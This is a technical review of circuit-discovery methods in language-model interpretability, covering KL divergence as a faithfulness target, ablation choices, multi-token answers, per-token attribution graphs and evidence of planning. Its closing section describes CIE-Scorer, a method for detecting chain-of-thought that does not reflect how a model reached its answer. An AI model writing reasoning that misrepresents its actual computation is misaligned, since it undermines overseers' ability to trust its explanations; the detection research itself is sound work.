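In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether KL can identify the better of two circuits of equal size. They ran four search methods on four language-model tasks and scored the resulting circuits by KL on 100 prompts. On another 100 prompts, they measured how often each circuit gave the full model's answer or, in the task about end years, any valid year. They call a pair misranked if the circuit with the better KL score did worse on the second set.

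Geng and colleagues tried three replacements for the signals from outside a circuit: activations from another prompt, averages over many prompts, and zeros. The table shows how often KL misranked pairs of circuits found by the same method. Edge-SP, like edge pruning, learns which edges to keep.

| Search method | Another prompt | Average | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
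| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

A KL score unrelated to the answers would misrank about half of the pairs of circuits that were not tied. KL did little better than that when activations were replaced with zeros, but much better when they were replaced with activations from another prompt. In the pairs it still misranked, the circuit with the better KL score gave the model's answer less often by only 0.9 to 2 percentage points on average. Each circuit had 300 test runs per task (100 prompts with three replacement prompts each), so one point is three runs. Some of these misrankings could be due to chance differences between the two sets of prompts.

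Others may arise because KL covers the whole distribution. A circuit can match the model's probabilities closely and still give a different answer when two answers are nearly tied. That explanation applies less to the task-specific metrics, yet they did no better overall. With activations from another prompt, the pooled misranking rate was 18.0% for KL, 16.4% for the logit difference and 17.6% for the probability difference. When Geng and colleagues instead made circuits by swapping components in and out of known ones, KL had the lowest rate, at 3.7%, compared with 6.1% for the logit difference and 5.2% for the probability difference. KL therefore seems about as reliable as the alternatives for ranking circuits.

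### What else changes a faithfulness score

The choice of replacement signals can matter more than the choice of metric. On the end-year task, KL misranked 4.4% of the circuit pairs made by swapping components when the replacement signals came from another prompt, but 53.4% when they were zeros. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the circuit with the better KL score did worse by an average of 26 percentage points. According to Ameisen and colleagues, Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation method.

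Geng and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the unusual inputs that components inside the circuit receive when the signals outside it are replaced. A circuit may score well because it works well with those inputs. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals that corrected the ranking on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. However, they tried up to 50 sets per pair, and the same search might also overturn some correct rankings. The result shows that the replacement signals can cause misranking, but not how often they are the main cause.

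Averaging over prompts is another source of variation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares two ways to average. The first divides the circuit's effect by the model's effect on each prompt, then averages how far these ratios are from 1. The second adds up the effects over all prompts before dividing.

Suppose the model's effects on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.8 and −0.1. The ratios of circuit effect to model effect are 0.95 and −1, which differ from 1 by 0.05 and 2, so the average error is 1.03. Dividing the totals instead gives 3.7/4.1, or 0.90, an error of 0.10. The circuit looks useless when the errors are averaged and good when the totals are divided, because the model had almost no effect to reproduce on the second prompt.

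The paper treats the large errors on such prompts as an artefact and favours dividing the totals. But errors in opposite directions can cancel in the totals. If the model's effect is 4 on each of two prompts and the circuit's effects are 6 and 2, the totals match even though the circuit is off by 50% on each prompt. KL divergence is never negative, so an error on one prompt cannot offset an error on another.

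Small denominators also affected *Beyond Patching*. On the two Pythia tasks about larger numbers, the clean and corrupted values were so close that the surviving share went above 1.5 and below −0.5, even for random rankings. These two tasks therefore can't be used to compare KL with other targets.

Most edges barely change the output, so their KL scores are tiny and rounding errors can exceed them. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) measured this in PyTorch on GPT-2 small. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 19.3% of the edge scores for indirect object identification and 45.8% for the task about end years were negative or off by more than 10%. The top 1,000 edges were still correct on both tasks. With bfloat16, a 16-bit format, only 85% of the top 1,000 edges for indirect object identification were correct. Calculating KL from the logits, as the paper proposes, raised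 that to 98% and removed the wrong scores in both formats.

### KL as a check on attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues used KL divergence to check attribution graphs, whose targets are mean-centred logits. This check is not circular, because KL divergence was not used to build the graphs.

For each of 20 prompts, they ablated every active feature in turn and measured the KL divergence from the clean output to the ablated one. They correlated this KL with three predictors: the feature's activation, the weight of its direct edge to the output, and its indirect influence, which counts all paths through the graph. Indirect influence predicted KL best, followed by direct edge weight and then activation. This supports using indirect influence to decide which features to prune.

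They correlated the logarithms of the values, which suits KL because, for small changes, KL grows with the square of a feature's effect on the logits. The logarithm turns the square into a factor of two, which does not affect a correlation. But logarithms give weak features as much weight as strong ones, and rounding affects weak features most. Even if the correlation over all features is good, a few important ones could still be in the wrong order, like f1 and f4 in the four-token example.

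The ablation method also matters. Ameisen and colleagues held the MLP outputs fixed over a chosen range of layers, so that the ablation could not change later features in that range. They repeated the test with different ranges because no single range captures a feature's entire effect.

### How much of the case for KL remains

The best evidence for KL divergence comes from experiments that scored circuits with a metric other than KL. In those experiments, circuits found with KL were about as good as those found with the task metric, and on some tasks they were smaller or more faithful. Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 200 million parameters and from tasks with known right and wrong answers.

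Researchers need KL least on tasks of that kind, since a logit or probability difference is available. KL is most useful for open-ended predictions, which have no task metric to provide an independent check on the circuit. Researchers would need some other test, such as using the circuit to predict how the model will respond to a new intervention.

A high score on an independent measure does not show that a circuit describes only one mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed equal parts of two unrelated tasks, addition and recalling which object is in which box, and searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. Measured by logit difference, the mixed circuit's faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit found on addition alone scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes, while the circuit found on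 boxes alone scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 15% were shared with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the box circuit and 28% with both.

The mixing comes from averaging edge scores over prompts, so it would probably occur with KL as well. It can also happen within one task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as sentences with two or three names, and found only 43 pairs in which each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. Testing a circuit separately on each kind of prompt would expose some of these differences, whichever target the researcher used to find it.

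## How can an answer of several tokens be made into one target?

Most of the circuits compared so far come from tasks with one-token answers. Many answers take several tokens because a tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, has a limited vocabulary. It usually gives a common word its own token and splits rarer words into several. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, tested models whose tokeniser keeps "admire" whole but splits "admires" in two. Full names, large numbers and expressions such as "2 * 5" also take several tokens.

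Researchers who study circuits usually avoid answers of several tokens. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, looked for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single prompt. They kept the results of their addition and multiplication problems below 1,000, probably because the model's tokeniser has one token for each number of up to three digits. They write that no study has fully solved the problem for longer answers, which require combining each component's contributions across several forward passes.

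### The chain rule

A model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the prompt and the tokens already written. For a prompt x and an answer y with tokens y₁ to yₙ, the chain rule of probability gives

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log P(y | x) = Σ log p(y_t | x, y_<t),

where y_<t stands for the answer tokens before position t. To calculate the sum, a researcher appends the answer to the prompt and reads the probability of each answer token from a single forward pass. This is *teacher forcing*: the model receives the given answer as its input, whatever it would have written itself.

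The table shows an answer of three tokens that becomes much less likely on a corrupted prompt.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean probability | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.388 |
| Corrupted probability | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.019 |
| Fall in log-probability | 3.00 | 0.03 | 0 | 3.03 |

The first token accounts for 99% of the fall, so tracing only that token would miss almost none of it. Suppose instead that the answer is "New York", whose two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 on the clean prompt and 0.9 and 0.1 on the corrupted one.

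| | "New" | "York" | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean probability | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Corrupted probability | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Fall in log-probability | 0 | 2.08 | 2.08 |

The answer is eight times less likely on the corrupted prompt, but a target on the first token does not change. "New" also begins "New Jersey" and "New Orleans", and the model's predictions distinguish them only at the next token. Before tracing the first token alone, one can check how much less likely each token becomes, which takes only one forward pass per prompt.

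The same caution applies to reading concepts out of a model's middle layers. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) measures how often the first token of a multi-token concept appears among a layer's top ten tokens. It treats a high rate only as a clue that the layer represents the concept, and separately tests whether the method can recover the whole phrase.

The sum also doesn't specify where the answer stops. It gives the probability that the model's output begins with "New York", including outputs that continue with "Times". *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) includes a final factor for the probability that the text ends. Numbers need a similar factor. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), models gave a total score from 0 to 24. The intended rule multiplied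 each number's probability by the probability that the next token was not a digit, so that the probability of "1" excluded outputs such as "12".

The stopping point can matter a great deal. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied methods that change a model's weights to correct a single fact. For one method, ROME, a judge model accepted 78% of the answers when each output was cut off at the length of the correct answer, but only 56% when the output ran to a normal stopping point, because the edited model often went on to repeat itself or add something wrong.

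### Attributing the sum

Since the answer's log-probability is a sum, its gradient is the sum of the gradients for each token. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) uses this to find neurons that promote a brand name. For each token of the name, it appends the earlier tokens to the prompt and applies integrated gradients to that token's log-probability. It then adds up each neuron's scores:

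score(neuron, y) = Σ score(neuron, y_t | x, y_<t).

The neuron's activation comes from a different position in the text for each token. A neuron could raise "New" at the end of the prompt and lower "York" by the same amount one position later, so its total would be zero. Tracing each token separately would keep the two effects apart.

Other methods use the same sum to score the words of the prompt. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses second derivatives as well as gradients, and reports that its computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of answer tokens. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) leaves out punctuation and formatting markers to reduce noise.

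Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, compare the response's probability given the full prompt with its probability when one prompt token is unknown, without using gradients. For the second probability, they average over every token that could stand in that place, weighting each by how likely it is there. The score is the logarithm of the ratio, like the 3.03 in the first example, which is the logarithm of 0.388/0.019.

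Adding up logits is riskier than adding up log-probabilities. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) applies AttnLRP to the logit of each generated token and averages the results. Raw logits contain an arbitrary constant, which distorted AttnLRP's rankings in GPT-2 and can differ between positions. Mean-centring the logits removes this constant, but their sum is still not the log-probability of the answer.

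### Length and the choice between two answers

Every extra token lowers the summed log-probability, so the sum can favour short answers, as *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) points out. This effect is hard to isolate, as Michaelov and Arnett's results with verbs show. Early in training, their models preferred "admire" to "admires" whatever the subject of the sentence. But the models had the same preference for verbs whose two forms were both single tokens, and Michaelov and Arnett attribute it to the plural form being more frequent in the training text. The preference did appear sooner for verbs whose singular was split into several tokens, which may be an effect of length.

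A common correction is to divide the sum by the number of tokens, but this can favor the longer answer too much. Suppose "admire" is one token with a probability of 0.25, and "admires" is two tokens with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.99. The summed log-probabilities are −1.39 and −2.31, which correctly rank "admire" higher, since it is about 2.5 times as likely. The averages are −1.39 and −1.16, which rank "admires" higher because its second token is almost certain given the first and so raises its average.

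Another correction subtracts the log-probability the answer has when the question is left out, to remove the advantage of answers that are likely in any context. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested both corrections on models that answer questions about images. Each raised accuracy on some questions and lowered it on others, depending on whether the correct option was shorter or longer than the rest. The average gains were small or negative.

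These corrections matter less for attribution than for choosing an answer. With one answer on one prompt, averaging divides every component's score by the same number, so the ranking stays the same. Subtracting a fixed baseline doesn't change the gradient. But averaging does change the result when a researcher combines prompts whose answers differ in length. It reduces the fall of 3.03 in the first example to 1.01, while a one-token answer with the same fall would keep the full 3.03 and count three times as much.

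Length also matters when the target is the difference between two complete answers. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) uses the average log-probability of each:

m = (1/|y|) Σ log p(y_t | x, y_<t) − (1/|y′|) Σ log p(y′_t | x, y′_<t),

where y′ is the rival answer and |y| is the number of tokens in y. It also never compares an option letter with a full answer. Either both candidates are letters or both are written out.

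Suppose that after "New", "York" has probability 0.8 on the clean prompt and 0.1 on the corrupted one, and "Jersey" has the rest. Without averaging over tokens, the log-probability of "New York" minus that of "New Jersey" falls from 1.39 to −2.20, a change of 3.58. The shared token "New" cancels out, so the target measures only the choice between "York" and "Jersey".

Averaging can disturb this cancellation. If the rival were "New Orleans" and the tokeniser split "Orleans" in two, "New" would have a weight of one half in the first answer and one third in the second. An intervention that made "New" less likely would appear to favour "New Orleans", even if it did not affect the choice between the cities. With sums, "New" would still cancel. A shorter answer starts with an advantage in the sum, but most of that advantage is the same in the clean and corrupted runs and cancels when they are compared.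 The summed difference is therefore probably the better target for two fixed answers.

### First-token circuits on complete answers

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, checked whether circuits found using the answer's first token also work for the whole answer. They had used EAP-IG to find circuits for ten language and arithmetic tasks, keeping the top 2.5% of edges, and tested each circuit on all ten tasks. They then re-scored the Qwen3-8B circuits on four tasks that can have longer answers, using the averaged difference above.

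| Task | Example answer | First-token faithfulness of the task's own circuit | Other circuits on complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating in words | "twenty-seven" | 0.57 | Little change |
| Writing an expression in words | "two times one plus three" | 0.98 | Broadly similar, but the word-calculation circuit did worse |
| Writing words as an expression | "2 * 1 + 3" | 0.99 | Broadly similar, but the word-calculation circuit did worse |
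| Finding the first term to calculate | "2 * 5" | 0.57 | Most language circuits did worse |

With first-token scoring, the word-calculation circuit had faithfulness scores of 0.57 and 0.59 on the two spelling tasks. It seems to have reproduced the start of those answers better than the rest.

The clearest change was on the task of finding the first term to calculate. Three language circuits, for verb agreement, pronoun gender and naming a category, had scored between 0.31 and 0.35 on the first token, more than half the score of the task's own circuit. Their scores fell on complete answers, which strengthened the paper's main conclusion that arithmetic and language tasks use largely separate circuits. Kisako and colleagues suggest that producing the complete term may be more demanding than producing its first token.

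Copying may partly explain why it is more demanding. After "6 + 2 * 5" and the forced prefix "2 *", the model can find the next token, "5", in the prompt. The three circuits that did worse come from tasks whose answers, such as "are", "she" and "flower", don't appear in the prompt. The one language circuit that didn't do worse finds the head word of a phrase, which does appear in the prompt. This pattern fits the copying explanation, but nobody has tested it.

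The comparison has two limits. First, Kisako and colleagues divided each score by the score of the task's own circuit under the same kind of evaluation, so the results would not show whether that circuit also did worse on complete answers. Second, they didn't search for new circuits with the complete answer as the target. In the "New York" example, every edge would score zero on the first token, so a first-token search could not find the edges that make the model predict "York". Re-scoring the circuit on the complete answer could show that edges were missing, but not which ones.

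### What a forced prefix gives away

Teacher forcing can make the later tokens of an answer much easier to predict than if the model had to write the whole answer itself. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) describes an extreme case. A model is given a graph with several paths leading out from one starting node and must write the path to a given goal. To choose the first step, it has to work out which path ends at the goal. Once the correct first step is in the prefix, the model can predict every later step by following that path.

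If a path has ten steps and only the first is a hard choice, averaging the log-probabilities gives that choice a tenth of the weight. Summing them gives it full weight, but a component that helps the model follow the path affects the other nine terms, so it may still outrank the component that determines which path the model takes. A researcher who wants to explain the choice should trace the first step alone, or the difference between two complete paths.

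Forced prefixes also inflate accuracy. In the three-token example, the model given the corrupted prompt would still predict the second and third tokens correctly under teacher forcing. It would score two out of three, although it would write the full answer only about 2% of the time. Yang and colleagues measured this inflation in an edited Llama-3-8B by comparing the share of answer tokens it got right with and without teacher forcing. In both conditions, they included task instructions in the prompts and cut the outputs at the correct length.

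| Editing method | Teacher forcing | Free generation |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 93% | 85% |
| FT-M | 94% | 80% |
| WISE | 84% | 59% |
| GRACE | 41% | 4% |

The methods that did worst in free generation gained most from teacher forcing. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) therefore makes free generation one of its main measures.

These results concern editing, but ablation experiments face the same problem. Calculating an answer's log-probability still requires teacher forcing, and the total correctly includes the low probability of the first token. However, the later tokens are not each separate evidence that the model can produce the answer. Letting the ablated model write its own answer is a useful extra test.

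### KL divergence over several positions

A KL target can also cover several positions. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposes two versions. With p for the clean model, q for the patched one and y* for the expected answer, *next-token patching* uses

KL(p(· | x) ‖ q(· | x)) + Σ KL(p(· | x, y*_<t) ‖ q(· | x, y*_<t)),

where the sum runs from the second answer token to the last. Each term compares the two models' full distributions at one position, after the correct earlier tokens.

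*Joint-token patching* compares the probabilities of all possible answers of the same length:

KL(P(y₁ … yₙ | x) ‖ Q(y₁ … yₙ | x)).

For two tokens, this equals

KL(p(· | x) ‖ q(· | x)) + Σ p(a | x) KL(p(· | x, a) ‖ q(· | x, a)),

where a runs over every possible first token. Next-token patching looks only at what follows the expected first token, while joint-token patching averages over all the first tokens the clean model might write. For an answer of one token, both reduce to ordinary KL.

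Suppose a patch changes only the probabilities after "New", from their clean to their corrupted values. The KL for the first token is zero. The KL after "New" is 0.8 log(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.9), or 1.36. Next-token patching therefore gives 1.36, while joint-token patching multiplies this by 0.9, the clean model's probability of writing "New", and gives 1.23. If that probability were only 0.1, the joint value would fall to 0.14, but the next-token value would still be 1.36. Next-token patching can therefore give a large score to a change that rarely affects what the model writes.

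The joint version is much harder to calculate. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a two-token answer has 50,000 possible prefixes and a three-token answer has 2.5 billion more. Amini and colleagues' method estimates the joint version by sampling answers from the clean model, calculating the exact KL at each position, adding up the positions in each sample and averaging over the samples. The estimate is correct on average and never negative. A simpler method, which uses only the probabilities of the sampled tokens, can give negative estimates and has a variance at least as high.

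Next-token patching gives the same value as Amini and colleagues' estimate from a single sample if that sample is the expected answer. Sun's two versions should therefore nearly agree when the clean model almost always writes the expected answer.

Both versions have a zero gradient at the clean output because every term in them has a zero gradient there. Sun used EAP-IG with five steps. In the main experiment, Sun applied next-token patching to addition in Gemma-2-2B. Sun divided the problems into 64 types by how many digits each of the two numbers had, scored the model's edges for each type and compared the rankings.

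The problem types fell into about five groups. Problems with a longer first number had different circuits from problems with a longer second number, and in some cases swapping the two lengths changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. The swap doesn't change the typical length of the answer, so the number of positions in the target is unlikely to explain the difference. But Sun didn't repeat the search with the first token alone, so it is unclear whether the later tokens affected the groups.

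In a second experiment, phi-1.5 evaluated expressions made of "True", "False", "and", "or" and "not". Sun describes the set-up as largely the same. The answers are probably single tokens, and if so, the two versions would be identical. A third experiment, on whether statements about sports are plausible, patched in activations from a run where padding replaced the model's response. Sun doesn't name the metric for this experiment. Sun doesn't describe any of the experiments as using joint-token patching, so its practical value remains untested.

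### Several wordings of one answer

Longer answers can often be worded in several ways. A model might write "New York" or "NYC", and a target on one wording would count a switch to the other as a loss. As with several spellings of a single token, the remedy is to add up the probabilities, here of the complete wordings, before taking the logarithm:

log [P(New York | x) + P(NYC | x)].

The wordings must not overlap. The probability of "New York" already includes every output that begins "New York City", so adding the probability of "New York City" would count those outputs twice. Multiplying each wording's probability by the probability that the answer stops there prevents this.

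Adding up the probabilities of an answer's different wordings can also change which answer ranks first. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* gives an example in which one option has two token variants, each at 0.25, and another has a single variant at 0.40. The first option has the higher total, 0.50 to 0.40, but a model that always picks the most likely token would write the second. The combined target then explains a preference between meanings, not the text that the model would produce.

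When an answer is a list, its items can often be given in more than one correct order. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), a model predicts which objects are in a box, and "the apple and the key" is as correct as "the key and the apple". The paper scores only the prediction for the first token, by counting how many of the k correct objects are among the k most likely tokens. This avoids penalising either order, but it doesn't test whether the model would output the second object after the first.

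### An option letter in place of the answer

A researcher can avoid multi-token answers by rewriting the task as a multiple-choice question. Wu and Barez's prompts list four options and end with "Answer: (", so the next token should be a letter. The target is the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other three.

Wu and Barez made the corrupted prompt by keeping the options and replacing the question with "Which is the most possible answer?". The circuit should therefore contain the edges that relate the question to the options. Another benchmark changes the option labels from letters to numbers. Wu and Barez argue that this mostly finds edges that match labels, rather than edges that help the model answer the question.

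They used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and scored each circuit's faithfulness from 0 to 1, penalising it for overshooting the model as well as for falling short. For each question, they built one circuit from the original wording and nine from paraphrases, then kept the one that scored best on the original. On a standard set of exam questions, circuits with 5,000 edges (1.3% of the model) averaged about 0.6. Circuits built from the original wording alone needed about 200,000 edges to match that. Choosing the best of ten favours circuits that score well by chance, but on astronomy questions the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 until they had more than 50,000 edges.

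However, the rewritten task differs slightly from the original. Instead of recalling "New York", the model has to recognise it in a list and link it to a letter, which *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* treats as a separate skill. That paper also describes a compromise in which the prompt lists the options without letters and the researcher scores the full text of each. This keeps the answer's own tokens in the target, but the model can still copy them from the prompt.

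Scoring by option letter and scoring by full sequence can lead to similar conclusions about behaviour. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) scored the same questions both ways. Accuracy differed by 2 to 3 percentage points, and the models' bias towards popular wrong options was almost the same. But similar answers can come from different components, so a circuit for the letter may leave out the components that recall the name.

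## When does each token of an answer need its own attribution graph?

A summed log-probability gives the complete answer one score and each component one total attribution. A researcher can instead explain the answer token by token, by building an attribution graph for the first token, appending that token to the prompt, building a graph for the next token, and repeating until the answer ends.

Separate graphs are worth the extra work when the model computes the tokens in different ways. Suppose a tokeniser splits "accountant" into "acc" and "ountant", and a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is an". To write "acc", the model has to get from financial records to a profession, so the graph for that token should lead to features for accounting. To write "ountant", it mainly has to finish a word, although it still has to rule out "accompanist" and "accordionist", so that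 graph should lead mostly to features that detect the start of a word. The split is hypothetical, but Hanna and Ameisen found features in Qwen-3 14B that promote the prefix "acc" and are separate from its features for accountants.

### Where a later graph stops

The graph of "ountant" treats "acc" as part of the prompt, so every path that reaches "acc" ends there. The model selected a profession when it produced "acc", so the graph of "ountant" may show little of how it did so.

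One remedy is to trace the influence assigned to an earlier answer token back through that token's own graph. Suppose that in the graph of "ountant", 75% of the influence ends at "acc", 15% at "financial records" and 10% at error nodes. In the graph of "acc", 80% ends at "financial records". The combined share of "financial records" is then 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.75, five times its share in the later graph alone. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses a similar idea for models that reason about images. It scores each token's direct contribution to each later token and also counts contributions that pass through the written reasoning.

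The combined share does not predict what happens when a feature is removed, because the model either writes "acc" or doesn't. A feature that raised the logit of "acc" would get credit for "ountant" even if the model would have written "acc" without it. To find out whether the feature matters, the researcher has to switch it off and have the model regenerate the whole answer. Hanna and colleagues note that the circuit-tracer library supports this, because it can keep an intervention in place while the model generates several tokens.

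*DeltaTrace* (2026) avoids the problem differently, by scoring the same response twice, once after the original prompt and once after a version in which end-of-text markers replace the prompt's words. It then divides the difference in score among the prompt's tokens. Because the response is identical in both runs, its tokens can't receive any of the credit. The method scores each prompt token but shows nothing about features.

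### Joining the graphs

The graphs of successive tokens overlap a great deal. A language model processes text from left to right, so appending a token doesn't change any activation at an earlier position. A feature on the word "financial" has the same activation and the same incoming edges in the graph of "acc" as in the graph of "ountant". A researcher can therefore match the two graphs node by node. Each later graph adds only the features at the new position and a new output node.

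Joining the full graphs and then pruning the result is safer than pruning each graph first, which may remove a shared feature from one graph but not the other.

The joined graph also needs a weight for each position. With equal weights, a long answer's easy tokens would dominate the ranking. One option is to weight each token by how far its log-probability falls on a corrupted prompt. In the earlier three-token example, this would give the first token 99% of the weight. This construction follows from how the graphs work, but it seems no one has published a test of it.

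### The acronym, whole and split

The prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" needs only one graph because its completion, "DAG", is a single token. In that graph, the features for single letters lead to features that promote any token starting with "DA", and then to features for "DAG" itself. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of each word's features. Reversing those for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "DA" features, as expected from the graph.

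If the tokeniser split the letters, the model would have to make three predictions: D after "(N", A after "(ND" and G after "(NDA". A graph of D alone would lead mainly to "Digital" and show little about the other two letters, even if the model had already computed them.

Three graphs could show whether the model prepares all the letters at once, which the original graph cannot. If it does, the graph of G should contain features at the position of the N that already represent the final G. If the model instead looks up each letter as needed, the paths from "Group" should run directly to the position of the most recently written letter.

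The model would also use the letters already written to determine which word to attend to next. After "(ND", it has to attend to "Analytics" instead of "Digital". With attention patterns held fixed, the graph for A can't show what caused that switch and might give the written D too little credit. The risk with "acc" was the opposite, that the written token would get credit that belonged further back.

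### Words prepared before they are written

A later graph is most likely to mislead when the model chose a word well before writing it. A team at Anthropic found such a case in 2025, when it gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the team traced "rabbit", important paths ran through features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active on the newline, before the second line began. The team had expected the model to find a rhyme at the last moment.

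Interventions supported this reading. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model much more likely to end the line with another rhyme and also changed the earlier words in the line, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". In 25 other poems, the team injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the newline, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. But the team found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems it examined.

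The graph of "rabbit" went back past six words of the answer to the newline, so a later token's graph can extend beyond the tokens just written. But it could not show that the plan had also shaped those six words. The team needed a separate graph of "like" to show this, and in that graph the same "rabbit" features promoted a comparison.

Hanna and Ameisen use these two findings to define planning. A model plans only if it represents a future word early and this representation causes the model both to write that word later and to write a context that prepares for it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin at the word "Texas" might cause the model to write "Austin". This would not count as planning, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

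The choice between "a" and "an" passes the test in Qwen-3 14B. Hanna and Ameisen switched off the features for the coming noun, and they also multiplied those features by five in sentences where a model had failed. The multiplication made "an" much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. The effect was far weaker when they held all other features fixed, so the noun features seem to act largely through other features that promote an article.

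Hanna and Ameisen also tested sentences in which four of five dogs leave, so the model has to write "is" before "1". The same kinds of intervention worked there. They use this result to answer the objection that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word and plans nothing, since "is 1" is much harder to regard as a single word.

They also forced models to continue from the wrong article. Even the best models then wrote the intended noun only 30% to 40% of the time, while models above 4B parameters wrote it more than 80% of the time after the right article. The article is therefore partly a result of the plan, but it also constrains what follows, so a graph of the noun should attribute some of the prediction to the article.

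### Where the plan sits

The results for rhyming couplets were less clear in the Qwen-3 models. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen reversed the features for the original rhyme and strengthened features for a different one. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words written under this steering led up to the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The graphs suggest that these models usually retrieve the rhyme from the first line when the second is almost finished.

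In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues found that all 23 open models they tested prepare for a rhyme before they reach it. The models ranged from 1 to 32 billion parameters and included Qwen-3. To steer a model toward a new rhyme, they took the average difference in activations between lines with the two rhymes and added it at a single token near the end of the first line. After the model wrote the second line, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply that word again. Steered lines led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to their own.

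The two tests may disagree because they differ in sensitivity. When the first line is removed, only the wording of the second can indicate a rhyme, so even slight preparation for the rhyme is detectable. Hanna and Ameisen kept the steering on while they compared the two contexts, and its effect may have masked a small contribution from the wording.

The position of the plan also varies between models. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, replaced the activations at one position with those from a line that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing them at the newline produced the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples, though the 95% interval is wide (48% to 78%) because they used only five pairs of prompts. The same replacement had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Those models relied on the last word of the first line throughout, even though a simple classifier could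 predict the coming rhyme from their activations at the newline.

Finding information at a position is weak evidence that the model uses it there, and the positions that matter can differ between models. Patching a few candidate positions before tracing takes little compute and shows where to look in the graph.

The researcher also has to choose which token to trace from. To learn where a rhyme came from, it makes sense to trace back from the rhyming word and look for features that were active before the line began. An earlier word is a better target for learning whether the rhyme shaped the line, provided that word would have been different with another ending.

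Maar and colleagues found such words by using KL divergence to compare the next-token distributions with and without steering, then examining positions where the divergence was large. In one couplet, Gemma2 9B wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". Steering towards a rhyme with "pain" changed "every trick" to "sun and rain". The two versions first differ at "every", about two tokens before the line ends, so the informative target is the logit of "every" minus the logit of "sun". Giving two attention heads their steered activations at that point recovered 89% of the change in this difference.

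### Selecting tokens from a chain of reasoning

Written reasoning can run to hundreds of tokens, which makes it impractical to build a graph for every token. In May 2026, Shen, Tan and colleagues proposed CIE-Scorer in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*. The method aims to detect reasoning that does not reflect how the model reached its answer, and it traces only a few tokens in each sentence. It selects these tokens in four steps.

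1. Measure how uncertain the model was when it wrote each token, and discard the tokens with the lowest entropy.
2. Replace each remaining token with an alternative and let the model finish the sentence again.
3. Score the token by how much the sentence's meaning changes and by the KL divergence between the model's later predictions after the two versions.
4. Raise the scores of uncertain tokens and keep the highest-scoring ones that don't duplicate each other.

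A token's importance is N(1 + βH), where N is the replacement score and H is the entropy, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and β is 0.5. A token with N = 0.7 and H = 1 scores 1.05 and outranks one with N = 0.8 and H = 0.2, which scores 0.88.

CIE-Scorer then builds one graph per sentence. It traces from the rightmost selected token and allows source features only at the selected tokens.

CIE-Scorer uses a small neural network to compress each of these graphs into a list of numbers, instead of merging the graphs node by node. Each list becomes a single node in a new graph of the whole reasoning. Each node represents one sentence and links to the next sentence, as well as to later sentences with similar numbers. CIE-Scorer builds a second graph by the same rule from the model's hidden states on the written sentences, and the distance between the two graphs is the unfaithfulness score. Training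 on labelled examples makes this distance small for faithful reasoning and large for unfaithful reasoning.

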